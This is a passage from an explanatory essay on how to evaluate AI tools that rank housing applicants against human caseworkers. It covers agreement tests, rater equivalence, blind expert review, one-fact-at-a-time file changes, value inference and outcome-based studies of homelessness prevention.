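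To correct for this, they weight each file by how rare its majority answer is. If the panel marks 10 files out of 100 as a priority, each of those gets a weight of 100/10 = 10, and each of the others gets 100/90, or about 1.1. The priority files then carry half the total weight, and a machine that always refuses priority loses on most of them.

Researchers can also adapt the test to other situations. To compare rankings, they can replace the scores with ranks. If the county fully trusts only one senior caseworker, they can test whether the machine or a junior worker comes closer to that caseworker's answers. If the county operates in five districts, they should report how many districts the machine passes in and apply the correction to all the comparisons together.

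On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the pattern of their failures is still of interest. In one dataset, experts had assessed replies to queer teenagers' questions on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the others, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A single overall result would have hidden this, so a county should test judgements of health, safety and ability to cope separately.

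### When different workers judge different files

Few agencies can get the same three people to read every file. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs several judgements of each file but allows different people to judge different files. A computer draws a random sample of the files, with repeats allowed, and three human judgements of each. It calculates how well the three agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, then swaps one of them for the machine's judgement and calculates agreement again. It repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times.

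The machine passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the mixed panel's disagreement is no more than a tenth higher than the human panel's. If the people agree at 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the allowance is 0.06 and the mixed panel has to agree at 0.34 or higher. The allowance shrinks as people agree more.

In simulations where the right answers were known, this version passed good machines more often than the earlier test did, at the same rate of false passes. About 100 files were often enough. But a machine that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. On a related measure, the Swiss child protection professionals' agreement about whether to remove a child was 0.24, so a machine that passed a test against such a panel would have met a very low standard.

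Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, in 201 combinations. With the best prompt for each, models passed in 95 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. High human agreement did not guarantee success. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but swapping in even the best model lowered it to 0.61 under the standard prompt. A county therefore cannot rely on a model's success at another task.

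### How many caseworkers is the machine worth?

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) measure a machine by the number of people whose combined judgement would do as well. They call this number "rater equivalence", also known as "survey equivalence". It shows how good the machine is, which a pass or fail result does not.

The method sets aside one caseworker's answers and scores the machine against them. It then scores a second caseworker against the same answers, then the combined answers of two caseworkers, then three, and so on. Researchers repeat this with different caseworkers set aside and average the scores. The machine's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel of caseworkers that scores at least as well as the machine.

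If one worker's reliability is 0.49, as in the earlier example, the average of k workers has a reliability of 0.49k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1)). The middle column of the table gives the average's correlation with one more worker, and the last column gives the highest correlation that a machine predicting the underlying judgement could reach with that average.

| Workers in the panel | Panel's correlation with one more worker | Perfect machine's correlation with the panel |
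|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A machine whose judgements correlate with those of single caseworkers at 0.60 predicts a caseworker's judgement about as well as the average of three other caseworkers does. At 0.67, it would do as well as the average of ten, so a small error in measuring the correlation can greatly change the number of caseworkers the machine appears to match.

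The table also shows how an evaluation can make a machine look better than it is. A machine exactly as good as a typical worker correlates with single workers at 0.49, but with the average of ten workers at 0.67, because averaging removes most of the workers' individual differences. An evaluator who compared that 0.67 with the 0.49 between two workers would wrongly conclude that the machine was better than a person. For this reason, Resnick and colleagues insist on scoring the machine and the people against the same answers.

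In case studies by Resnick and colleagues, a program that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.2 raters before its probabilities were adjusted and 7.6 after. A program that judged the credibility of news was worth 0.48 raters. They interpret this as equivalent to asking one person about 48% of the items and guessing from the overall average on the rest.

The machine that Ana, Ben and Carla tested agrees with a single worker on 80.3% of files on average, compared with 81.3% for a colleague, so it is worth slightly less than one caseworker, although it passed the alternative annotator test. That may be enough to replace one tired worker's first reading, but not a case conference, where an outreach worker may know something that isn't in the file. Rater equivalence assumes that people judge separately from the same information, so it doesn't measure what they could achieve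 by talking.

### Scoring against a spread of views

Many evaluations combine the panel's answers into a majority vote and score the machine against that. Resnick and colleagues show that this score can hide how divided the caseworkers are. Suppose 60% of all caseworkers would mark each file in a set as a priority. A machine that marks every file as a priority agrees with a randomly chosen caseworker 60% of the time. Against the majority of three caseworkers, it scores 65% on average, and against the majority of a very large panel it scores nearly 100%.

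They recommend scoring the machine against each worker separately and averaging the scores, at least where people can reasonably disagree or where getting an obvious case wrong is worse than getting a borderline one wrong. Both conditions apply to housing priority, but neither applies to plain facts in the file, such as whether someone has diabetes. For those, the county should check the medical record rather than poll its staff.

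A machine can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. Cross-entropy then penalises it by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer a worker chose. On files where 60% of workers said yes and 40% said no, a machine that gives yes a 60% probability has an average penalty of 0.67. One that gives yes a 95% probability has an average penalty of 1.23, because its penalty is large for each worker who said no. The average penalty is lowest when the machine's probability matches the workers' split.

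The alternative annotator test is less suitable here. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal machine under their test gives the majority's answer or, for numerical scores, the average. As we saw earlier, averaging the judgements of risk-minded and benefit-minded workers can put a household first that none of them would have chosen.

One solution is to test the machine separately against different groups of people. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot conversations were safe, with raters in 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but three of them failed among Latinx raters, and only one passed in every group. A county could group its caseworkers by whether they put vulnerability or benefit first, and require a machine that is meant to follow one of these principles to pass with the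 caseworkers who hold it.

Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter variant in which a machine fails if it makes the panel agree much less or much more. More agreement can mean that the machine has hidden a real difference of opinion. Before asking a machine to reproduce a spread of views, though, the county should look at the files that workers judged twice to see how much of the spread is mere inconsistency, which a machine shouldn't copy.

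### Blind review

All of these tests compare answers, but when two answers differ, one may be a serious mistake or both may be acceptable. The developers of MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, faced this problem because infectious disease specialists often disagreed about the best treatment.

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes two early studies in which experts reviewed the program's advice and approved of about 75% of it. The developers could not tell whether that was good, since nobody had measured how much of a specialist's advice other specialists would approve. The reviewers also knew they were assessing a computer and seemed to judge it more strictly than they would a person.

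*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), later reprinted in edited form as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, fixed both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases, making sure to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set.

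For each case, eight specialists from other institutions first wrote down what they would do, then rated all ten recommendations as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The recommendations appeared in random order and in a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better (out of 80) | Cases where most reviewers approved (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
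|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's 65% was a good score compared with the human scores, though it would have looked poor on its own. The study is stronger evidence that MYCIN performed at the specialists' level than that it outperformed them all. The method was sensitive enough to rate the student far below the specialists, but the gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which does not establish that MYCIN was better.

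A county could copy this design. Caseworkers, the machine and a trainee would each choose which of five households should get a flat and give a short reason. Experienced workers from another county would make their own choice, then rate the others without knowing who made them. Including a trainee would show whether the reviewers can recognize weak judgement. The county should also include the decision of the worker who met the families, as Yu and colleagues included the treatment actually given.

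Anonymity would be harder to keep than it was for a list of drugs. Reviewers might recognize a language model by its prose, so one person should rewrite all the reasons in the same plain form. The county could also check whether the review was blind by asking reviewers to guess which choices came from the machine.

Reviewers' time is scarce, and some reviewers in an earlier study of MYCIN took more than a year to return their forms. One way to save time is to send them only the cases where the program and the human disagree. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* did this for urinary tract infections in Lima, Peru. Physicians agreed with the program's main recommendation about half the time, and where they disagreed, a blinded panel usually preferred the program's. The study rightly does not conclude that the program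 was better overall, because the panel did not review the cases where program and physician agreed, and both could have been wrong in those.

### Changing one fact at a time

Reviewers can approve of a choice that the machine made for a bad reason. To test the machine's reasons, researchers can change only one fact in a file and compare how much people's scores and the machine's scores change. Some of the changed facts should matter morally and others should not. Here are invented priority scores, out of 100, for four versions of Maria's file.

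| Version of the file | Caseworkers' average | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 78 |
| A day center now keeps her insulin cold | 60 | 76 |
| A free clinic treats her, so she has no emergency room visits, but her insulin still spoils | 79 | 55 |
| She has a different surname | 80 | 78 |

On the original file, the machine's score is only 2 points from the caseworkers'. When the file is changed so that the insulin is safe, the caseworkers' score falls by 20 points and the machine's by 2. When only the place of treatment changes, the caseworkers' score moves by 1 point and the machine's by 23. The machine's score depends on emergency visits, while the caseworkers are judging the danger to Maria. Changing the surname affects neither score, so a test that changed only names would have missed this difference.

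No caseworker should see two versions of the same file, because anyone who did would notice what had changed and guess the purpose. The county therefore has to assign each worker one version at random, and disagreement among workers makes small effects hard to see. If 20 workers read each version and their scores have a standard deviation of 20, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(20²/20 + 20²/20), or about 6 points. A shift of 20 points would stand out, but a shift of 5 could easily be chance. Averaging the effect of the same change over many files reduces the error.

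The county also has to decide in advance which facts should matter, because caseworkers may respond to ones that should not. If they score Maria lower under a different surname, a machine that does the same matches their reasoning, including their prejudice. The test report should therefore state how far each change in the facts shifted the caseworkers' scores and the machine's, and how far it should have shifted them under the county's rules. It should also state how often an irrelevant change altered an individual answer, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the average, as most did in the triage study.

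The effect of one fact can depend on another. A sister nearby may be a source of help, but not if her husband is the man the applicant fears. To test this, the county needs four versions of the file, with and without the sister and with and without the danger from her husband. If the machine subtracts the same number of points for the sister whether or not her husband is dangerous, it is not weighing her as the caseworkers do. The versions must also be believable, since a file in which a 19-year-old has been homeless for 21 years tests only whether the reader notices the mistake.

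## What can agreement with human decisions not show?

Suppose the county tests the machine and finds that it agrees with caseworkers on more than nine files in ten. That result is useful, because frequent disagreement would need a very good explanation. But agreement leaves several questions open, including some that testing more files could not answer.

### What a record of placements leaves out

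Past placements reflect vacancies and admission rules as well as need, as they did in St. Louis, and they depend on whether anyone could reach the household. The county may want to test the machine on them because caseworkers' time is expensive, but a match would not by itself show that the machine judges need as a caseworker would.

Failing to reach some applicants can distort the test even if every flat is identical and everyone is eligible. Suppose a caseworker ranks 100 applicants by need and phones them in that order until she has filled 10 flats. Only every second person answers, starting with the second, so she houses the people ranked 2, 4, 6 and so on down to 20. The table shows how three machines would score against her placements.

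| Machine | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ranks all 100 applicants exactly as she did | 0.94 |
| Puts the 50 people who answer the phone first, in her order, then everyone else | 1.00 |
| Knows only who answers the phone | 0.78 |

The machine that copies the caseworker's judgement perfectly gets the second-highest score. The top-scoring machine ranks the person she considered neediest 51st instead of first, because that person did not answer. The third machine has no information about need and still gets a respectable score.

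An agency does have a reason to consider whether someone can be reached, since it cannot hold a flat empty for a person nobody can find. But it could send an outreach worker to look for that person without lowering their priority. It could also record whom caseworkers want to house before anyone tries to reach those people, and test the machine against that record.

### Errors that people share

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares moral judgement with arithmetic. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A machine that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce this mistake, so its agreement with them would not show that it was good at arithmetic.

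The same problem can arise in housing. Suppose caseworkers decide whether each of 100 applicants is a priority, and they all make the same mistake on 15 of them because very ill applicants played down their symptoms. One machine copies the caseworkers' decisions exactly. Another gives more weight to the hospital letters in the files, and gets 13 of those 15 right and 83 of the other 85.

| | Agrees with caseworkers | Correct |
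|---|---|---|
| Machine that copies caseworkers | 100% | 85% |
| Machine that uses the hospital letters | 85% | 96% |

When caseworkers make mistakes, a test of agreement would give a higher score to a machine that repeats them than to a better machine that avoids them. The same applies to prejudice. In the 1960s, a machine that copied the Seattle dialysis committee's preference for people of high social standing would have scored very highly on agreement with the committee.

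The county seldom has a record of which decisions were correct. When a machine disagrees with several experienced caseworkers, the machine may well be wrong, so agreement is a sensible place to start. The county can then review the disagreements, preferably without telling reviewers which answer came from the machine. But reviewers with the same training as the caseworkers may make the same mistakes, so they need evidence that the caseworkers overlooked, such as the hospital letters.

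Copying an acknowledged expert doesn't avoid the problem either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response was supported or opposed by four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. The ethicist also said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the answers. It needed one answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would approximate the advice of the person who trained it, including their mistakes.

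### Twenty unusual files in a thousand

Suppose a county has 1,000 files, 980 ordinary and 20 unusual. One of the unusual files is that of Peter, whose mother looked after him and has just died. Two vendors offer machines with the following results.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with caseworkers on ordinary files | 960 of 980 | 940 of 980 |
| Agrees with caseworkers on unusual files | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
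| Overall agreement | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Machine A agrees with caseworkers more often overall, but it disagrees with them on nine-tenths of the files where a service most needs discretion. A machine could disagree on all 20 of those files and still reach 98% agreement overall.

The county could sensibly let the machine handle ordinary files and give the unusual ones to people if somebody could tell them apart. But Peter's form looks like that of a man with few problems, so a quick check might miss it. If caseworkers read the 100 files that looked strangest, and these included 15 of the 20 unusual ones, the machine would still handle the other five without anyone noticing.

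Low agreement on the 20 files can also come from the caseworkers, who may disagree with each other about these files more than about any others. The county should measure that disagreement first.

### Decisions made with the score in view

A comparison with caseworkers is much less informative once they have seen the machine's answers. Suppose caseworkers working alone would agree with a machine on 70 files out of 100. The county then shows them the machine's answers, and they adopt those answers on half of the 30 files where they would have disagreed. Agreement rises to 85 files, although nobody has changed the machine. If the county later retrains the machine on these decisions, some of the training data will be the machine's own earlier answers. Older scores such as the VI-SPDAT, which St. Louis caseworkers were supposed to consider, have the same problem.

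Seeing a score does not always make workers more likely to agree with it. Pokharel and colleagues cite research by Kawakami and colleagues in which child welfare workers rejected recommendations they thought unsuitable in context, despite pressure to conform. A worker who distrusts the machine might also reject answers she would have reached on her own.

A worker who changes her decision to match the score may be right to do so, because the score may have helped her notice something she had missed. To distinguish this from deference, the county could have workers record their decision and reasons before they see the score, and then record any change. It could do this for a random share of cases to save time. But workers who have used a score for years may have absorbed its priorities, so it is best to collect some judgements before introducing the machine.

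### The same answers from a different process

Better data would reduce all of the problems described so far, but the philosopher Ned Block raised one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that would remain even if a machine gave the right answer every time. Hoffman had already pointed out that a formula can reproduce a judge's ratings without working as the judge does. Block argued that a machine could hold an entire conversation as a person would and still have no intelligence.

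Block was arguing against the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block first fixed some of the test's obvious weaknesses, such as its reliance on judges who may be easy to fool. His improved version defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

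He then described a machine that meets this standard. The number of different conversations that two people could type in an hour is finite. In his example, a huge team of programmers writes down every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them.

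This machine would always reply sensibly, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess, because the grandmasters chose them.

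Block uses the machine as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, so he argues that it only has to be possible in principle. Building it may be impossible in practice. In a rough estimate he considers, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language shows this, rather than its inner workings.

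Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible answers, such as looking them all up, do not count as intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He thinks that if we met Martians who talked and traded with us, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent because their minds worked differently from ours.

Someone could build a machine like Block's for a short form. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of answers, and a phone could store a panel's decision on each. The machine would agree with the panel on every possible form. It would also pass any test that changed one fact at a time, because the panel's decision on the changed form would be stored too. The same considerations would therefore affect the machine's answers and the panel's to the same degree, although nothing inside the machine weighs them.

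If the form contained everything that mattered, an agency might reasonably not care how the machine works. But the panel could ask Peter how he will manage without his mother, and the stored table has no entry for his reply. No one can check a machine's answers to every possible case note or conversation. The agency therefore has to predict how the machine will behave in untested cases, and knowing how it works can help.

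### Separating values from mistakes

An agency might want a machine that does what caseworkers are trying to do, but without their mistakes. To build one, the agency would have to separate a caseworker's values from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can do this from her behavior alone.

If a caseworker chooses between applicants who differ only in whether they drink, and always gives the flat to the one who does not, at least four explanations fit those choices.

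| What she values | How she gets from her values to her choices |
|---|---|
| Housing sober people first | She makes no mistakes |
| Housing whoever is in most danger | She always underestimates the danger of drinking |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit regardless of what she values |
| Housing people who drink first | She always does the opposite of what she values |

All four predict exactly the same choices, although the last two are absurd. The difference between the first two matters a great deal to the agency. If the first is true, a machine that applies her values will favor the sober applicant, but if the second is true, a machine that corrected her mistake might often choose the applicant who drinks.

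Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's values as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion, turns those values into behavior. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π = p(R).

For any behavior and any set of values, some planner turns those values into that behavior, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the values are. We can also make up values to fit. If we assign 1 to everything the caseworker does and 0 to everything else, a planner that chooses the action with the highest number reproduces her behavior perfectly. If we put a minus sign in front of every number, a planner that chooses the lowest does too. Watching her for longer would not help identify her values, since all this holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every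 situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we also cannot find the right explanation by choosing the simplest one that fits, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the caseworker's behavior, and the made-up ones contain little else. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably longer. Reversing both her values and her planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we cannot even use simplicity to tell whether she wants to help applicants or harm them.

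The comparison of lengths depends on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. But the reversal alone shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

What does help is an assumption about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some of them, because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Several kinds could be useful to an agency:

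- It could assume that caseworkers usually choose what they value more and that their errors are random. If a worker puts Maria ahead of James nine times out of ten, she probably thinks Maria's need is greater. But this assumption treats every consistent mistake as a value, so it would favor the first explanation in the table even if the second were true.
- It could assume that workers have a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to harm in the distant future, and estimate its strength along with their values.
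- It could study workers on tasks where everyone knows the goal, learn how they go wrong, and assume that they go wrong in similar ways when judging need.
- It could assume that what a worker says after careful thought reveals her values better than her choices do.

The last of these is often the most practical. If the caseworker reads the medical evidence on drinking and says that she had underestimated the danger, the second explanation becomes much more likely. She could still be wrong, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values. But it is better for an agency to write such an assumption down, so that caseworkers and applicants can dispute it, than to leave it hidden in the machine's training method.

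### The moral Turing test

A machine's arguments may show things that its decisions can't. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges compare what a person and a machine say about moral questions. The machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. But a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than the person, so the three also suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are morally better and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

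In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to basing a moral Turing test on imitation, because a machine might pass by deceiving the judges or despite reasoning poorly. They would prefer designers to build systems that explicitly represent the norms behind their decisions, so that others can verify them. A points formula largely meets this standard, since anyone can read its rules, but the VI-SPDAT shows that a procedure people can inspect may still define need badly. Language models don't meet the standard, because nobody writes down their norms in a form that others can check line by line. The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and again in a reply published in 2025.

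Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of both tests. They took ten short scenarios, such as a man robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money or someone wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and collected explanations of why each act was or was not wrong. The human explanations were the best from a class of 68 undergraduates, and the others were GPT-4's first answers. A sample of 286 American adults compared the human and GPT-4 explanations without knowing that a machine had written any.

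The participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better overall than the student's and agreed with them more. They also considered their author more trustworthy, rational and virtuous, though not more compassionate. Out of ten pairs, they chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author about three more times than the student, on average. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. But when the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Many thought they could tell from the answer's length and choice of words.

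The results concern how good an explanation seems to people who read it once. A caseworker could write a moving explanation for giving James the flat without noticing that Maria's insulin was spoiling. Most people can tell without help that armed robbery is wrong, and the students were not experts. Pokharel and colleagues cite Dillion and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the public sees language models' moral expertise as at least equal to that of professional ethicists, but they call such confidence misplaced when a model has not been tested on real decisions with serious consequences.

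### Testing for competence

Researchers have since proposed tests of moral competence that depend less on giving the expected or most convincing answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticizes existing evaluations for mainly checking whether a model matches human judgements. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), describes one difficulty as the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. It recommends tests designed to expose a model's failures as well as tests designed to confirm its abilities. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a task for which such evidence would be essential.

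Kilov and colleagues tried to test competence directly. They asked people and six language models to do five things with each scenario:

1. Identify the facts that matter morally.
2. Say how important each fact is.
3. Explain why it matters.
4. Combine the reasons into a judgement.
5. Say what further information would help.

Almost 600 people then compared pairs of answers. In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, no model did worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The researchers suspected that the scenarios were too easy because their writers had left out most irrelevant facts. The models might also have seen the scenarios in training.

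The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. Assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the lay person's on this task an estimated 41% of the time, compared with 53% in the first experiment. The models did about as well as people at explaining why facts mattered and reaching a conclusion.

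This is close to the problem a caseworker faces, because nothing in Maria's file marks the spoiled insulin as important. But the lay answers were the best of several, and the models are now old. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. It recommends trying a leading model on one's own moral questions. Doing so is a good way to see how much models have improved, but it doesn't reliably distinguish good judgement from convincing prose.

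Kilov and colleagues' test also partly has that problem, because it relies on members of the public to decide whose answer is better. In the second experiment, professional moral philosophers did no better than lay people, perhaps because they have no special skill at such cases, or perhaps because the assessors could not recognize it. A county that used the same five tasks could reduce its reliance on opinion by putting a decisive fact in each file, such as a medicine that needs refrigeration, and checking whether the machine finds it.

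### Judging the product

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, thinks we should worry less about how a machine reaches its answers. He argues that if a machine reliably writes judicial opinions that people consider sound, it should be allowed to serve as a judge. He sees no reason to treat judging differently from medical diagnosis, where we would use a reliable program whether or not we called it intelligent.

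Volokh proposes a competition between a program and, for example, ten average performers at the same job. Each completes ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. It does not have to match the best performers, because an employer cannot fill every post with them. He would also introduce such systems gradually. A program might first draft opinions for human judges, and could begin deciding cases itself if judges consistently found its drafts persuasive.

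Volokh's standard is more demanding than agreement with past decisions, because it also requires the program to justify its results in writing. The panel could prefer the program to the human judges where they had made a mistake, so the program would not automatically lose marks for disagreeing with them.

Volokh judges an opinion by whether it persuades the panel. That makes some sense for legal argument, but he says that finding facts, which is much of a caseworker's job, requires a different test. An excellent argument for housing James is worthless if it rests on a false report that Maria has a refrigerator. The persuasion test also does not protect applicants against a prejudice that the panel shares.

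Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges would be undesirable in principle even if they could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide, because their predictions would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. Volokh could answer that litigants need a sound decision with sound reasons, and that they cannot inspect a human judge's thinking either.

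That is a good answer where a panel can examine each decision and its reasons. It is less convincing when the panel has examined a hundred decisions and the machine will make ten thousand more. We have long experience of how people who handle a hundred cases well deal with the next one, but much less of how a machine's mistakes are distributed. An agency that judges a machine only by its output therefore needs to test it on a wider range of cases than it would a new caseworker, and to keep checking its decisions after it starts work.

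## Are better outcomes stronger evidence than agreement?

Caseworkers and a machine can agree and both be wrong, so a county might prefer to look at what happened to people afterwards. Suppose it has 100 places in a program that helps families keep their homes. It could check how many of the families its caseworkers chose would have entered a shelter without help, then do the same for the families the machine would have chosen. This comparison doesn't assume the caseworkers were right, so it can show whether the machine chose better.

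### Fifteen facts in New York

New York City's Homebase program offers families at risk of homelessness help such as legal assistance, emergency money and mediation with landlords. Intake workers originally decided which applicants were eligible. In *A model for targeting prevention services to families at greatest risk*, Shinn, Greer and colleagues (2012) followed 11,105 applicant families for three years to see which entered a shelter. They then built a points formula from 15 facts about each family, with each fact worth one to three points.

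The workers had judged 62.4% of the families eligible. When the formula selected the same share, it found 29% more of the families who later entered a shelter. In the published version, *Efficient Targeting of Homelessness Prevention Services for Families* (2013), the gain was 26%, and the formula missed almost two-thirds fewer of these families than the workers had. Those last two figures imply that the workers selected about 71% of the families who entered a shelter, and the formula about 90%. Selecting the same number of families at random would have included about 62%. However, the workers missed some families because they had to refuse those living outside their office's area, not because they misjudged risk.

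Vanderbilt University (2013) reported that the city adopted the formula. Families with at least 7 points out of 25 normally get full services, and the others usually get one or two visits. In *Periodic Evaluations of Risk Assessments*, Mullen, Ghesquiere and colleagues (2022) checked the formula on 58,674 applications from 2013 to 2016. Within two years, 13.7% of families at or above the cutoff applied for shelter, compared with 5.9% of those below it. The cutoff selected 87% of the families who applied for shelter, but also 74% of all applications.

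### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps tenants facing eviction pay overdue rent, roughly in the order they apply. In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) built predictive models that use about 7,000 facts per tenant from court, health and social service records. Each month, a model lists the 100 tenants most likely to use homeless services in the next year. The table compares the models with simpler ways of choosing 100 people.

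| How the 100 tenants were chosen | Average share who used homeless services within a year |
|---|---|
| Best models | 20% |
| Most recent use of homeless services | 15% |
| Longest wait since a court allowed the eviction | 3% |
| At random | 2% |

One fact about past homelessness therefore did three-quarters as well as 7,000 facts. The models also depended heavily on that history. One of the best found 55% of the people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who were about half of all the people who became homeless. Under the existing process, more than 80% of the tenants who received assistance in one period had never been homeless, so switching to the model would move much of the money to a different group of people.

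Tests on old records can also include information added after the date of the prediction. Vajiac and colleagues found at one point that a missing age strongly predicted whether someone would become homeless, because services had filled in some people's ages when they came for help after that date. To rule out such errors, the researchers made a list in September 2022 and waited a year while the county carried on as usual. Of the 100 people on the list, 22 used homeless services, including 17 who had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it.

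### The outcome nobody sees

These studies show who became homeless given the help they got. An agency never sees what would have happened to the same family with different help. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determined which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) were recorded.

Suppose three agencies each have 200 applicant families and help 100 of them.

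| Agency | Helped families who would have entered a shelter without help | Helped families who did enter | Other families who entered | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 20 | 20 | Workers chose high-risk families, and the help halved their risk |
| South | 20 | 20 | 20 | Workers chose at random, and the help did nothing |
| East | 5 | 5 | 35 | Workers chose low-risk families, and the help did nothing |

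Nobody can observe the first column of numbers. Without it, North and South look identical, although North kept 20 families out of shelter and South kept out none. If North's workers had chosen every family with an eviction notice, a model fitted to its records would not count an eviction notice as a risk. An agency that followed the model might then stop helping the families who needed it most.

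East's program appears to be the best, although it helped nobody. Marybeth Shinn similarly told Vanderbilt University that programs could look even more effective by "offering services only to millionaires".

The New York comparison also has this problem, because the families the workers chose could get services. If the services kept some of them out of a shelter, the comparison counted those correct choices as mistakes. Shinn and colleagues found no sign that any risk factor worked differently among eligible families, but that check could miss a benefit that lowered every family's risk by the same proportion.

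The services could have changed this result substantially. NLIHC's *NYC homelessness prevention program reduces participants involvement shelter system* describes a randomized trial of Homebase in which 8.0% of participants spent at least one night in a shelter within two years, compared with 14.5% of families who did not get the program. If services reduced shelter entry by the same proportion among the families the workers chose, the 71 of every 100 shelter entrants whom they chose would have been about 129 without help. Adding the 29 entrants they did not choose gives 158, of whom the workers would have found 82%. This calculation is rough because the trial covered different families, but it suggests that the formula's advantage was smaller than it looked.

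Homebase workers can still change a family's level of service with a supervisor's approval. Mullen and colleagues found that 3.7% of the families workers moved up to full services later applied for shelter, compared with 25.8% of those they moved down. The researchers suggest that the workers' judgments of risk were less accurate than the score. But the families moved up also got more help, so the same pattern could appear if workers had correctly identified the families that full services would keep from applying for shelter.

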